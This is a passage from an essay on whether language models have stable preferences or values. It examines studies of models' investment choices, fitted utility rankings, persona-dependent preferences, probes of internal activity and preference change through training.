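### A stable order with unstable strengths

Models' choices about money look more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so two models could recommend quite different portfolios to the same saver.

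Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model is a random utility model by construction. To write each word or part of a word, it scores every candidate and then draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. This is mathematically the same as adding a certain kind of noise to each score and choosing the highest. But it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences, because the scores could change completely whenever the question did. They therefore tested whether the scores stayed the same when only irrelevant details changed.

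The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both risk and return. But moving an option to a different position could change its score. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. These changes mostly affected the strength of a preference, not its direction, so they altered a model's choice only when two options were close.

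This helps to explain why the studies seem to disagree. The accuracy of 0.944 that Zhou and Ackerman report measures how often the fitted scores predict which option a model picks. A ranking can predict choices well even if the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent with each other. Strong stochastic transitivity and the tests for mixtures depend on those strengths, so they are much easier to fail. The order of the options also matters most when the comparison is close, and a choice between disloyalty and disrespect for authority is probably closer than most choices between investments, or between an asteroid and a kayak.

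### What a good fit would show

If a later model passed all these tests, its fitted utilities would predict its answers to many new questions, which is useful to know about a system that gives advice. They would not show that its aims were good, because a model can choose consistently in pursuit of bad aims.

They also wouldn't show that the model's ranking reflects its values. A model with accurate information about city sizes will choose consistently when asked which of two cities is larger, and Thurstone scores will fit its answers very well, but that doesn't mean it values large cities. Similarly, a model asked which outcome it prefers might give the one people generally think is better. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar rankings, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. This is what we would expect if the models were learning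 a common opinion, though people also get many of their values from the opinions around them.

The ranking might belong to a character the model is playing instead of the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and calculated each one's utilities by the same method. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same model could therefore produce very different rankings when told to play different parts. The helpful assistant that answers when nobody assigns a part may be another character, but its preferences still matter in practice if it is the one that nearly always answers.

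A mentalist would want evidence of an internal state that causes the choices. Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's utility from a larger model's internal activity as the model read a description of that outcome. But a model could contain this information without using it to choose, just as it contains the populations of cities. Stronger evidence would come from changing that activity and checking whether the model's choices, and its work, changed as the utilities predict.

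Researchers can also change a model's preferences by training it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained another model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified. A model that is easy to retrain could still have values, since people's values can change too. A few years at Bennington College changed its students' politics for life. But those students went on to vote and argue for their new views, and there is still little evidence that language models act on their new preferences in a similar way.

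If a utility function fit a language model's choices poorly, that wouldn't settle whether the model has values either. People choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and the order of the options affects their moral judgements. Nora has values although no single utility function represents them. If a language model reliably refused to help with something harmful, however anyone phrased the request and whatever they offered in return, that would be better evidence that it cared about avoiding harm than a consistent ranking of parrots and kayaks.
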